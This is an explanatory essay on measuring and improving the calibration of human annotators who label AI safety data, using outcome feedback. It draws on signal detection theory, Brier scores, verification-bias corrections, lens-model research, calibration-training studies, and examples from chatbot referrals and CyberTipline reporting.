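# Calibrating human annotators of AI safety data through outcome feedback

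## Safety labels, outcomes and the meaning of calibration

Companies that run AI systems pay annotators to read conversations and model outputs and judge, under a written policy, whether each item is harmful or how harmful it is. This judgement is called a safety label. Annotators rarely learn what happened next. If an annotator dismisses a user's threats as fiction, for example, they may never find out whether the user went on to hurt someone. Outcome feedback means telling annotators, after they have labelled an item, what followed, so that their later labels may change. Whether this improves the labels depends on what counts as improvement, because annotators can come to agree more with their colleagues without being right more often.

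### What annotators judge

An annotator may label a prompt, a model's reply or a whole conversation, and may have to answer more than one question about it. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (Berlin and Swanda, 2026) separates intent (an attempt to cause or obtain harm) from content (harmful material that appears in the conversation). A user who asks a chatbot to draft a defamatory message about a coworker shows harmful intent even if the chatbot refuses. Asking for a summary of a public forum thread shows no harmful intent, although the summary may repeat abuse directed at a real person. If the annotator can record only one label for each conversation, people who use the labels later cannot tell whether the intent or the content was harmful.

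Engineers use safety labels to train models and the filters that block harmful content in real time. Evaluators use them to measure how safely a model behaves, and enforcement teams use them to decide which accounts to ban, investigate or report to the police. A single wrong label matters more in enforcement than in a training set, where it is one among many. A wrong label on an account can send the police to an innocent person's home or leave a dangerous person uninvestigated.

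A label is also right or wrong only relative to some definition of harm. Berlin and Swanda, of Cisco, had one language model apply several definitions to the same 392 conversations. For non-violent crime, the labels differed on 20.9% to 58.7% of conversations, depending on which two definitions were compared. An annotator can therefore apply the policy faithfully and still pass an item that leads to harm. In that case the policy is at fault, and correcting the annotator would be a mistake.

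### From an automated flag to an outcome

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system detected a ChatGPT account and sent it to human review, according to the company's letter to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence. The company had to decide whether the user had broken its usage policy and whether to refer the user to the police. It banned the account but made no referral because it did not see credible and imminent planning. On 10 February 2026, the user killed two family members at home and then opened fire at a secondary school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, the broadcaster DW reported. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) gives the police count as eight people killed and about 25 injured.

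OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes the company's general procedure. Classifiers, reasoning models and other automated tools flag conversations. Trained reviewers then read the flagged exchange together with the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss it, find a violation or escalate it for closer review. Investigators assess the most serious cases against structured criteria, with help from mental health and behavioural experts, and the company notifies the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk to others. Users can appeal, and according to OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*, the company reverses the action if the appeal succeeds.

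An outcome is an observation made after labelling that bears on whether the label was right, such as an attack, an overturned appeal, or attack code that turns out to work. An item is a confirmed case once an outcome has established that it was harmful. The Tumbler Ridge account is a confirmed case, but it is unclear whose judgement the attack proved wrong. Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* reports the province's allegation that OpenAI's reviewers found a credible risk and recommended a referral, which the company's leadership declined. If that is true, the reviewers were right, and the feedback should go to the people who set or applied the rule for referrals. Feedback therefore requires a record of who made each judgement and which question they were answering.

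Other outcomes are harder to interpret. IBTimes UK's *'If I Can't Have Her, Nobody Can'* describes a Florida case in which OpenAI told the FBI about a man's threats against a former girlfriend. He pleaded guilty to three charges, including aggravated stalking and written threats to kill. His lawyer says that he owned no firearms and is not violent. In Brazil, police held a man for 54 days after OpenAI passed on conversations about killing his son. He denies any such intention. Daily Pakistan's *Man arrested for Planning Son's Murder using ChatGPT* reports that prosecutors had filed no formal charges when he was released. The plea confirms that the Florida threats were criminal, but the Brazilian case so far confirms very little. In both cases, the arrest made it impossible to observe what the man would have done if left alone.

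### Accuracy, consistency and calibration

Suppose two annotators label the same four conversations. Two are harmless conversations in which a novelist drafts violent scenes. In each of the other two, a user politely asks how to find the new address of a former partner who has cut off contact, and later stalks that person. Both annotators flag the novelist's drafts and pass the polite requests, so they agree on every label even though all four are wrong.

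Accuracy is the share of labels that are right, here zero. Consistency is agreement between annotators, or of one annotator with their own earlier labels, and here it is perfect. A company that checked only agreement would have no reason to worry about this pair. The example is invented, but the type of error is not: Berlin and Swanda found annotators flagging death threats with no identifiable target, on the strength of the violent wording, without working through the written rules. (Real annotators also agree much less than these two. Three people given the same definition of non-violent crime failed to reach a unanimous label on about 30% of conversations.)

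Calibration is the match between an annotator's stated confidence and how often their labels prove right. An annotator who is 60% sure of each of a hundred labels, and right on sixty of them, is perfectly calibrated but not very accurate. A colleague who always claims to be certain and is right 90% of the time is more accurate, but worse calibrated. The difference matters when someone acts on the stated confidence, for example by first investigating the flags annotators are most confident about.

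### Hits, misses, false alarms and the threshold

An annotator can flag a harmful item (a hit), pass a harmful item (a miss), flag a harmless item (a false alarm) or correctly pass a harmless item. According to OpenAI's account of the Tumbler Ridge review, the same file was a hit on whether there was a policy violation and a miss on whether to make a referral.

Two different properties of the annotator lie behind these counts. Sensitivity is how well the annotator separates harmful from harmless items, whatever their readiness to flag. The threshold, which signal detection theory calls the criterion, is how much evidence of harm the annotator needs before flagging. Signal detection theory is the framework that psychologists use to study decisions made on uncertain evidence, and its usual measure of sensitivity is

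d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. Take an annotator who flags 84% of harmful items and 16% of harmless ones. The two z values are about +1 and −1, so d′ is about 2. A more cautious colleague flags only 50% of harmful items, but also only 2.3% of harmless ones. Those z values are 0 and about −2, and d′ is again about 2. The colleague is no worse at telling the items apart and simply demands more evidence.

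Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, argues in CityNews' *Expert warns of incorrect flagging amid OpenAI standard review* (2026) that any system for flagging users must draw a line somewhere between role-play, fantasy and serious intent, and will produce false positives. He expected OpenAI to wrongly flag more users as it strengthened its reporting. Shortly after the Tumbler Ridge attack, the company had defended its high threshold for referrals on the grounds that an unannounced police visit can be distressing and that referrals raise privacy concerns, according to CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026).

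A gain in sensitivity looks different from a change in threshold. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*, of November 2026, announced a new image classifier. Business Standard's *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings* reported that early internal tests suggested the classifier could cut the number of images needing review by 48% while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones. A stricter threshold on the old system would also have shortened the queue, but it would have missed more abusive images. The same distinction applies to people. If annotators flag more and catch more harm after feedback, we still have to check their false alarms before concluding that they have learned anything.

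Prevalence is the share of items in a stream that are truly harmful. It depends on the stream, not the annotator, although low prevalence tends to make people more reluctant to flag items.

### Scoring stated confidence

To measure calibration, a company has to ask annotators for a probability and not only a yes or no. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, then compares that probability with what happened:

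Brier score = (p − y)²

Here p is the annotator's stated probability that the item is harmful, and y is 1 if it proves harmful and 0 if it proves harmless. Lower scores are better. An annotator who gives 0.9 scores 0.01 if the item proves harmful and 0.81 if it proves harmless. An annotator who gives 0.5 scores 0.25 either way. In practice, evaluators average the score over many items.

The score, where lower is better, gives annotators a reason to report what they believe. If an annotator believes the chance of harm is q but reports p, they should expect a score of (p − q)² + q(1 − q). They cannot change the second term, and the first is smallest when p equals q, so exaggerating or hedging makes their expected score worse.

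A calibration table groups items by their stated probability of harm and compares that probability with the share of each group that proved harmful. The figures below are invented and describe one annotator's labels for 200 conversations.

| Stated probability of harm | Conversations | Proved harmful | Share harmful | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 10 | 10% | 0.09 |
| 30% | 40 | 8 | 20% | 0.17 |
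| 50% | 20 | 7 | 35% | 0.25 |
| 70% | 20 | 9 | 45% | 0.31 |
| 90% | 20 | 12 | 60% | 0.33 |

This annotator is well calibrated at the low end and overestimates harm everywhere else. Where they stated 90%, only 60% of the conversations proved harmful. Some of the gaps could be due to chance. If the true rate in the 50% row were 50%, seven or fewer of the 20 conversations would be harmful about 13% of the time. The gap in the 90% row is much too large for chance to be a plausible explanation, because a gap that large would occur less than one time in a thousand if the true rate were 90%.

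The average Brier score over all 200 conversations is 0.168. An annotator who read nothing and gave every conversation the overall rate of 23% would score 0.177 and be perfectly calibrated, so calibration alone is not enough. Replacing the stated probability for each of the five groups with the share of that group that proved harmful would lower the score to about 0.149. Sensitivity would not change, since every conversation would keep its place in the ranking. The Brier score thus combines how well the annotator sorts conversations with how closely the stated probabilities match the observed rates of harm, and the table is needed to tell the two apart.

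The table also requires knowing the truth about all 200 conversations, including the 140 that the annotator thought were probably harmless. Companies do not publish anything close to this. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that OpenAI did not disclose how many of those referrals led to arrests or charges, and referrals are the cases that concerned it most.

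### What a company can tell an annotator

Consider again the annotator who passed a polite request for a former partner's address. There are five different things that the company could tell this person afterwards:

- The real outcome: police have arrested the user for stalking.
- The answer to a known-answer item, also called a gold question. The company planted the conversation in the queue with a label fixed in advance, and now reveals that label.
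- What other annotators said: four out of five colleagues flagged the conversation.
- The reason the label was wrong: under the policy, helping to locate someone who has cut off contact counts as facilitating stalking, however polite the request.
- A summary of past performance: last month the annotator passed six of the 20 harmful conversations in their queue, or was right less often than their stated confidence implied.

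Only the news of the arrest is outcome feedback in the strict sense. A known-answer label is only as reliable as the experts who set it. Seeing colleagues' labels can make annotators more consistent without making them more accurate; our two annotators would have reassured each other if they had compared notes. An explanation identifies the feature of the conversation that should have been the warning, which the annotator would have to guess from the arrest alone. A summary evens out the luck of single cases, but someone must have the answers before they can compile it. An overturned appeal is a borderline case. It counts as an outcome because it comes after the label and bears on it, but it is also another human judgement, sometimes made with more information than the annotator had.

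In practice a company may combine several of these kinds of feedback, which makes it hard to tell which one changed the labels. Most of the evidence concerns the four kinds other than real outcomes, and much of it comes from medicine, visual search, crowdsourcing and forecasting. There is no known controlled trial in which researchers gave safety annotators the real-world outcomes of their cases and then measured their later labels.

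## Which labels ever receive an outcome

Most safety labels never receive an outcome, and whether one does depends partly on the label itself. Somebody may investigate a conversation that an annotator flags, but if the annotator passes it, the company will usually hear of it again only if harm follows and someone traces it back to the chatbot. A company that simply forwards the outcomes it happens to receive will therefore mislead annotators about their own accuracy.

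### Where outcomes come from

An incident report may come from a victim, a relative, a journalist or a security firm. It can show that an annotator wrongly passed an item, but only if someone connects the harm with the conversation and the company still has the conversation. This can take a long time. About eight months separated OpenAI's review of the Tumbler Ridge account from the attack. Incident reports almost never confirm that an annotator was right to pass something, because people don't report conversations that led to no harm.

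Appeals mostly concern flags. A banned user can object the same day, so the outcome may come quickly. But some wrongly banned users will open another account instead of appealing, and some rightly banned users will appeal anyway, so the share of appeals that succeed is not the share of flags that were wrong. On social media, a person who reported a post can also object when the platform leaves it up, and the EU's Digital Services Act gives them a right to do so. A private conversation with a chatbot usually has no third party who could report it.

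Police and child-protection investigators can establish facts that annotators can't determine from what is on the screen, such as who the user is and whether a child is in danger. But they see few items beyond those that companies report to them, and their cases can take years. In the Moderated Content podcast episode *Stanford Internet Observatory's CyberTipline Report*, former Yahoo security chief Alex Stamos recalled a colleague who worked on a case in 2014 and was still testifying about it in 2021.

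Other labels concern what a piece of code can do. If an annotator judges that a model has written a working exploit (code that uses a security flaw to break into a system), an engineer can run it against a vulnerable copy of the software on an isolated machine and may have the answer within minutes. The engineer can also run code that the annotator passed, so either label can receive an outcome. A successful run confirms that the code works against that version of the software. A failed run is less conclusive, since an attacker might need to change only one line to make the code work. Neither result shows whether the user was a criminal or a tester with permission to attack.

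Later expert review can cover any item, at any time, if a company chooses to pay for it, but it confirms only what the experts think. It can still lead to large corrections. In 2025 Amazon scanned public web data before using it to train AI models, and reported 1,098,047 suspected items of child sexual abuse material to the CyberTipline, the US channel for such reports. Amazon (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that people later reviewed the items, confirmed 4,376 and judged the other 99.60% to be false positives. These flags came from software, not annotators, and the review covered only flagged items, so it could not reveal any abuse material that the scan had missed.

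### What companies learn from the CyberTipline

US law requires companies to report child sexual abuse material they become aware of, but not to look for it. The nonprofit National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs the CyberTipline, which received 21.3 million reports in 2025, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports sent to NCMEC in the first half of 2026 but does not include their outcomes.

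NCMEC tries to locate the user and makes the report available to the police there. In the United States this usually means one of 61 regional task forces on internet crimes against children, which may investigate the report, hand it to a local police department or close it. Officers can then record the result on a form by choosing a status, such as arrest, conviction or closed, and a reason if they close the report. NCMEC's *CY 2023 Report to the Committees on Appropriations* (2024) lists the options.

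Only some of these reasons indicate whether the label was correct. If the officer records that the alleged child is an adult, the label was probably wrong, but the image may still be what the annotator thought it was when the officer could not locate the suspect. A company that counted both as false alarms would teach its annotators to approve images of real abuse from users who hide their location well.

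Officers have no general duty to fill in the form, and most agencies send little or no feedback. The table compares feedback on 2023 reports with the number of reports NCMEC made available.

| Recipient | Reports made available | Instances of feedback | Feedback per 1,000 reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| US task forces | 908,762 | 312,343 | 344 |
| Local US police | 1,978 | 27 | 14 |
| Federal agencies | 2,106,300 | 465 | 0.2 |
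| Police outside the US | 33,504,858 | 76,683 | 2.3 |

The last column is only a rough guide, because some reports go to several agencies and one report may receive feedback more than once. Still, the task forces respond at a far higher rate than anyone else, though they receive only about one report in 40. Their rate was higher in 2021, at 557 per 1,000, when they received fewer than half as many reports.

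Little of this reaches the person who made the judgement. *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues, 2024), which drew on interviews with 66 people in industry, law enforcement and civil society, found that companies rarely learn the outcome of a report or get comments from police on its quality. When officers do fill in the form, NCMEC's system is designed to show companies general statistics about closed reports, so annotators cannot learn which of their own labels were wrong. Staff at one small platform had sent about five reports in recent years, checking each by hand, and had never heard back about any.

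Some companies look for substitutes. One counts the legal demands for further data that follow its reports, as a rough sign that police are investigating. Another asks police abroad about its most serious cases. But a legal demand shows only that an officer found the report worth pursuing. (Not everyone wants to know more. One employee was too busy to follow up, and another thought that learning the outcome might further invade people's privacy.)

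The law also discourages feedback. In 2016 a federal appeals court held that NCMEC is a governmental entity or agent. If NCMEC told companies what to look for, courts might treat the companies' searches as warrantless government searches and throw out the evidence. NCMEC therefore hesitates to put advice on good reporting in writing, according to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System* (2024). This problem is specific to searches that may end in a US prosecution, so it does not stop a company from telling its annotators about successful appeals or its own expert reviews.

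### A usable report is not the same as a correct label

The feedback that companies do receive mostly concerns whether police can use a report. X.AI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sent over 135,000 reports in 2025. More than 90% were at first unusable because they contained too little information about the user, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026). The company later resubmitted them with more detail, which made it easier for police to investigate but did not change the accuracy of the original judgements about the material.

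The same problem affects the figures for Snapchat. The Senate Judiciary Committee reported that police could not act on over 80% of the Snapchat reports they gave feedback on. The company, Snap (2026), replied that one task force now found about one report in two usable, up from perhaps one in five a few years earlier. Neither figure is a false-alarm rate, and both could be right, since the first depends on which reports officers chose to comment on and the second is one task force's rough estimate.

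Police feedback can nevertheless change how a company labels. After talks with NCMEC in May 2024, Snap began to consider whether a user knew or might have known they were talking to a child before it applied the label "online enticement", which gives a report priority. Reports under that label fell by more than half in the following months, partly because Snap filed some cases under other headings. Police may now find the urgent cases sooner. But to know whether the labels became more accurate, someone would also have to check how many real enticement cases moved to a lower-priority heading.

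Sometimes the information needed to judge a label never arrives. Meta's software estimates users' ages and may conclude that someone who claims to be an adult is a child. Police told the company that its reports did not explain this conclusion well enough to get a court's permission to request records, so they could not find out whether the user was a child. Meta (2026) says it rewrote the explanation in March 2025 and included more of the surrounding conversation. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley's Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* (2026) lists similar improvements at other companies, including more location data and longer chat histories. These changes should let police settle more cases if they have the time.

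Delay also prevents some labels from receiving an outcome. Companies once had to keep reported material for only 90 days, and had often deleted it by the time police asked for more. Pfefferkorn (2024), in *Marking Progress in the Online Child Safety Ecosystem*, notes that a new US law, the REPORT Act, extended the period to a year. Pfefferkorn also wants police to work with researchers to find out how many reports lead to investigations and prosecutions.

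Even an arrest may be weak evidence of the annotator's skill. The Stanford Internet Observatory describes how two reports can look alike, each about a user who uploaded a single abusive image, yet one investigation leads nowhere while the other uncovers ongoing abuse. If both images were illegal, both annotators labeled them correctly, and praising the one whose case led to an arrest would reward luck.

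All these outcomes concern items that a company flagged. Evidence about the items it missed has to come from elsewhere. Some comes from the public, who made 170,193 reports to the CyberTipline in 2025. NCMEC noticed that Roblox, a gaming platform popular with children, sent very few reports of groups that coerce children into harming themselves, compared with the number the public sent about Roblox. This suggests that Roblox was missing cases or failing to report them. The comparison does not show which conversations an annotator had passed, or whether an annotator had seen them.

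### Learning from selective feedback

Selective feedback arrives for some judgements and not others, depending on what the judgement was. Psychologists have studied it mainly in settings such as hiring, where employers see how the people they hired perform but never how the rejected applicants would have done.

Einhorn and Hogarth (1978), in *Confidence in Judgment*, explained why this can keep people confident in poor judgement. Suppose 80% of applicants would do the job well. An employer who picks at random will see, on average, four successes for every failure, and may credit the successes to their own judgement. Hiring someone can also help them succeed, for example because new employees receive training that rejected applicants do not.

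Safety annotators see a different pattern of outcomes because harmful items are rare. If they flagged items at random, nearly all their flags would be wrong, and investigators would soon tell them. They are less likely to notice if they pass too many items, because almost all the items they pass are harmless and most of the harmful ones are never discovered.

*Constructivist Coding* (Elwin et al., 2007) proposed that people who receive no feedback assume the outcome they expected, and remember it much as if they had seen it. A laboratory experiment in the paper supported this account over one in which people learn only from the outcomes they observe. If annotators do the same, each conversation they mark as harmless and hear nothing more about will strengthen their belief that similar conversations are harmless. This is a prediction, because the participants were not safety annotators.

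Selective feedback also makes the judgements harder to evaluate afterwards. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) examines this problem in decisions such as bail, where a court can observe whether a released defendant commits a crime before trial, but not what a jailed defendant would have done. Researchers cannot simply assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones with similar records, because the judge may have noticed something in the courtroom that is not in the records.

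Their solution, which they call contraction, uses the fact that some judges are more lenient than others. Suppose the court assigns cases at random, and one judge releases 90% of defendants while another releases 80%. Researchers can have an algorithm choose which of the lenient judge's released defendants it would jail, until only 80% of that judge's cases remain released. The researchers know how all the remaining defendants behaved, so they can compare the algorithm fairly with the stricter judge.

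A company could adapt this to annotators. Suppose it assigns conversations at random, one annotator flags 5% of them and another flags 3%, and experts investigate every flag. The company can keep only the first annotator's most confident flags, up to 3% of the conversations, and compare how many flagged conversations in each set prove harmful. This would show which annotator picks out harm better at the same flagging rate, but not how much harm the two failed to flag.

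### How a 60% hit rate can look like 97%

Suppose annotators label 10,000 conversations, of which 100 are harmful. They flag 60 of the harmful ones and 198 of the harmless ones.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60 | 198 | 258 |
| Passed | 40 | 9,702 | 9,742 |

The true hit rate is 60%. Suppose investigators correctly resolve all 258 flags, but the company learns of only two of the 40 misses, through incident reports. It then knows of 62 harmful conversations, of which its annotators flagged 60. The apparent hit rate is 60/62, or 97%. If the company treats every other passed conversation as harmless, it will estimate sensitivity (d′) at about 3.9, when the true figure is about 2.3.

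The annotators also get a distorted impression of their own errors. They hear about 198 false alarms and two misses, a ratio of 99 to 1, although they made about five false alarms for every miss. If they try to correct the errors they hear about, they will flag less.

The company might not notice the damage. Suppose the annotators become more cautious and flag only 40 of the 100 harmful conversations. If the company still discovers one miss in 20, it will learn of three of the 60. The apparent hit rate will fall from 97% to 93%, while the true rate falls from 60% to 40%.

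### Auditing what annotators passed

A random audit can correct this. The company draws 1,000 of the 9,742 passed conversations at random and asks experts to read them. On average, the experts will find about four harmful ones. If they find four, the company can estimate the number of misses as 9,742 × 4/1,000, or about 39. The estimated hit rate is then 60/(60 + 39), or 61%, which is close to the true rate.

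With only four misses found in 1,000 conversations, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 11 to 99 misses among all the passed conversations, which puts the hit rate between roughly 38% and 85%. That range excludes the apparent 97%, but it is too wide to be of much use for detecting a modest improvement after feedback. An audit of 3,000 conversations would typically find about 12 misses and narrow the range to about 50% to 75%.

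The experts also have to be very accurate. If they mislabel one in 200 harmless conversations as harmful, they will add about five false discoveries to the four real ones, and the estimated hit rate will drop to about 41%. A second expert should therefore check every conversation they label harmful in the audit, which takes little work because there are so few. The experts can also miss harm, which makes the annotators look better than they are. An audit also reduces privacy, since people must read hundreds of private conversations that nobody had found suspicious.

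A company can make better use of the experts' time by sampling more heavily where it expects to find misses. It might audit half of the passed conversations that a classifier rates as risky and one in 20 of the rest. Each miss found in the risky group counts as two in the estimated total, and each miss found among the rest counts as 20. This works well if most misses fall in the risky group. If several are found among the rest, the estimate becomes unstable, because each one adds 20 to the total.

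### The correction for verification bias

Medical researchers face the same problem, called verification bias, when they evaluate diagnostic tests. Doctors are more likely to order a biopsy when a scan looks suspicious than when it looks clear. If researchers count only the patients who had a biopsy, they leave out many of the cancers that the scan missed and overestimate the share of cancers it catches.

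The bias from selective checking can remain after a random audit if the company analyses the results carelessly. In the example, experts have verified 258 flagged conversations and 1,000 passed ones, and found 64 harmful conversations, 60 of which were flagged. Dividing 60 by 64 gives a hit rate of 94%. This is wrong because the experts checked every flagged conversation but only about a tenth of the passed ones.

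Begg and Greenes (1983), in *Assessment of Diagnostic Tests When Disease Verification Is Subject to Selection Bias*, gave the standard correction. It estimates the share of harmful items separately among flagged and passed items, then weights each share by the size of its group:

hit rate = (F × h₁) / (F × h₁ + P × h₀)

Here F and P are the numbers of flagged and passed items, and h₁ and h₀ are the shares of each that prove harmful when experts check them. With F = 258, h₁ = 60/258, P = 9,742 and h₀ = 4/1,000, the formula gives 61%, as before.

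The correction assumes that, among items with the same label, harmful ones are no more likely to undergo checking than harmless ones. A random audit ensures this. Incident reports violate it, because the harm itself is what brings the item to light, so the company must not add the two misses that surfaced on their own to the four that the audit found. If experts also check every passed conversation that drew a complaint, the company should estimate h₀ separately for conversations with and without complaints. (Statisticians can also estimate error rates with no verified items at all, but only under stronger assumptions.)

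An audit large enough to evaluate a team may still be too small to teach its members. If ten annotators had shared the work in the example, the four misses the experts found would have come from at most four of them, leaving at least six with no missed case to learn from.

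## What outcome feedback teaches a person who judges

An annotator who learns the outcome of every label still has to interpret each one. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to write an urgent message from a bank to its customers. The annotator puts the chance of a scam at 20% and passes the conversation, because the policy requires a flag only when harm is more likely than not. A month later the user sends the message to thousands of strangers and empties several accounts. The annotator may have misjudged the request, but if one in five such requests is part of a scam, the 20% estimate was correct.

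A single outcome therefore justifies only a small change in belief. Suppose the annotator thinks it equally likely that 20% or 40% of such requests are scams. One confirmed scam should raise the probability they give the higher figure from 50% to 67%, and one harmless outcome should instead lower it to 43%. They would need about 30 outcomes to become 95% sure of either figure.

Real conversations make this harder because they contain several cues at once. This user wanted an urgent tone, misspelled the bank's name and claimed to work in marketing. The annotator cannot tell from the outcome which of these deserved more attention. They may decide that urgency is the warning sign and start flagging banks' genuine fraud alerts.

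### The lens model

The psychologist Egon Brunswik compared judgement to looking through a lens. People cannot see the truth directly, so they infer it from cues, and each cue predicts the truth only some of the time. They can go wrong by relying on a weak cue or ignoring a strong one, or by weighing the same cues differently from one day to the next. Later researchers put this into an equation:

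achievement = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

Achievement is the correlation between a person's judgements and the truth, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relationship. Rₑ is how well the cues predict the truth with the best possible weights. Rₛ is how consistently the person applies their own weights, and G is how closely those weights match the best ones. The term with C covers anything the person notices that a weighted sum of the cues leaves out. It is often small, and the example below sets it to zero.

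Suppose Rₑ is 0.7, Rₛ is 0.8 and G is 0.9. Achievement is then about 0.50. Even an annotator with perfect weights and perfect consistency would reach only 0.70, because the rest depends on facts that are not in the conversation. After a wrong label, the annotator cannot tell whether the cause was a bad weight, a lapse in consistency or bad luck. If they blame the weights and revise them after every surprise, they will become less consistent. If Rₛ fell to 0.6 as a result, achievement would drop to 0.38.

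### Outcomes compared with information about the cues

Psychologists have studied this kind of learning in experiments with hundreds of trials. In each trial, participants see several cues, predict an answer, and are usually told the correct one. In an experiment by Hoffman and colleagues, three cues accounted for 88% of the variation in the answer and chance for the other 12%. A participant who weighted the cues perfectly could have reached a correlation of 0.94 between predictions and correct answers. After 200 trials with outcome feedback, the average participant had reached 0.21.

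In a 1980 review of such experiments, the psychologist Berndt Brehmer concluded that people do not learn the best strategies from experience, even with massive practice, because they lack a good way of thinking about chance. Jacoby and colleagues found in 1984 that people who ignored outcome feedback in a complex decision task performed better than those who used it. This doesn't prove that using the feedback made people perform worse, since those who ignored it may already have been more skilled.

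The main alternative is cognitive feedback, which concerns the cues and how a person uses them. A 1989 review by Balzer, Doherty and O'Connor divided it into three parts. For the requests to write a bank's message, they would look something like this:

- Task information describes how the cues relate to the truth: misspelled bank names are common in confirmed scams, while urgent wording is almost as common in harmless requests.
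- Cognitive information describes how the annotator uses the cues: this annotator's labels depend mostly on urgent wording.
- Functional validity information describes how well the judgements match the truth: the annotator's estimates have a correlation of 0.4 with the outcomes.

Balzer, Sulsky and colleagues (1992), in *Task information, cognitive information, or functional validity information*, tested which of these parts affect performance. *Effects of cognitive feedback components, display format, and elaboration on performance*, a follow-up by Balzer, Hammer and colleagues, including some of the same researchers, reports that task information was the necessary part. This makes sense because the other two can reveal a problem without showing the annotator how to fix it.

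An earlier experiment had a similar result. In *Effect of Lens-Model and Outcome Feedback in a Social Judgment Analogue* (1974), 96 people sorted human-like figures into categories using four facial cues. Those who received feedback about the cues learned significantly more about how the task worked than those told only whether they were right or wrong, even though the cues fully determined the correct category and chance played no part.

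Extra information about the cues does not always help. In Castellan (1972), *The Effect of Different Types of Feedback in Multiple-Cue Probability Learning*, 972 people each completed 300 trials, using yes-or-no cues to predict a yes-or-no answer. Besides the outcomes, some participants periodically learned their percentage correct, some learned how strongly each cue predicted the answer, and some learned how strongly they had relied on each cue. None of these additions improved performance.

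*The effectiveness of feedback in multiple-cue probability learning* (2009) found across three experiments that feedback on yes-or-no tasks could help if it enabled participants to work out whether each cue pointed to yes or no. An accurate table of coefficients may still leave people unsure of this. Many safety labels are also yes-or-no judgements, so telling an annotator "a misspelled bank name makes a scam more likely" may be more useful than giving them a precise weight.

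But someone has to know what each cue indicates. In the laboratory, the researchers chose the rules, while a company would have to estimate them from confirmed cases. Users who want to avoid detection will also change their wording once they notice what gets them banned. Still, the company has a big advantage over any single annotator because it can pool the outcomes. If 20 annotators each learn of three confirmed scams, none has seen enough to find a reliable pattern, but an analyst with all 60 and a comparable set of harmless requests might.

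### Teaching people how confident to be

Calibration training works only on people's stated confidence and does not teach them which cues to use. The best-known demonstration is Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's *Training for calibration* (1980). Participants answered 200 two-choice general knowledge questions in each of 11 sessions and stated how likely each answer was to be correct. After each session, they received a personal calibration graph and scores, which a researcher discussed with them for five to ten minutes.

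The participants' calibration improved considerably, and almost all the improvement came after the first round of feedback. A second experiment with only three sessions produced the same pattern. The skill carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. About a third of the participants used probabilities quite well on some tasks before training, so a company that trained everyone would waste part of its effort.

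Benson and Önkal (1992), in *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters*, compared this kind of summary with plain outcomes. Participants forecast the results of 55 football games in each of four sessions and received feedback before each of the last three. Outcome feedback had very little effect. Feedback on calibration improved calibration, and the improvement again came in a single step, this time between the second and third sessions. Feedback on how well the forecasts separated wins from losses was hardly more useful than outcomes.

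Outcome feedback worked better in a stock-price experiment by Önkal and Muradoğlu (1995). Calibration improved in every feedback group, including the group given simple outcomes. The forecasters' skill improved only if they received a detailed performance summary or saw the outcomes in the same format as their forecasts. This is encouraging for companies, because reformatting an outcome takes little work. For example, if annotators choose among five probability ranges, the company can show them which range each outcome supports.

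Stone and Opel (2000), in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, tested whether confidence and skill need different training. They showed 84 students slides of artworks and asked for the probability that each work came from the later of two periods. Between two rounds of 100 slides, one group received graphs of their own calibration and a few minutes of advice, a second attended a half-hour art history lecture with a short quiz, and a control group did an unrelated task.

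On the difficult slides, the students who saw their calibration graphs cut their overconfidence from 19 percentage points to 11, but their accuracy barely improved, from 56% to 58%. The students who attended the art lecture raised their accuracy on these slides from 57% to 71% but remained just as overconfident. On easy slides, their overconfidence grew from 4 points to 11.

The calibration group's improvement also looks partly like a general drop in confidence. On the easy slides, these students went from 4 points overconfident to 2 points underconfident. Kelly and Mandel (2024) found a clearer case in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*. They tested 70 Canadian analysts before and after a three-to-four-hour commercial course that includes both outcomes and performance summaries. When asked for ranges they were 90% sure contained the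 right number, the analysts began overconfident and became better calibrated. But on true-or-false questions, they began underconfident and became more so. Kelly and Mandel concluded that the course had made the analysts less confident but no better at monitoring their own judgement.

This could easily happen to safety annotators. The invented annotator in the earlier calibration table overestimated harm everywhere except at the low end. If a manager tells this annotator only that they overestimate harm, they may lower every estimate, including the ones that were already correct, so the manager should show them the whole table.

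Short, automated training has a weaker record. In *Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration*, Martin and Mandel (2025) ran two experiments, with 610 and 871 people. Participants chose which of two urban areas had more inhabitants and stated their confidence. One group learned whether each answer was right and how many they had answered correctly. Another also received a score for each confidence judgement and a summary of their over- or underconfidence. Neither group's calibration improved. Martin and Mandel noted that successful training usually involves intensive sessions with an experienced facilitator, which would be expensive for a company with thousands of annotators.

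Still, automated feedback may work if it lasts longer. In *Domain-General Enhancements of Metacognitive Ability Through Adaptive Training*, participants who received feedback on their calibration over eight sessions of a visual task became better calibrated, and some of the benefit carried over to a memory task. A control group that received feedback only on its performance did not show the same improvement.

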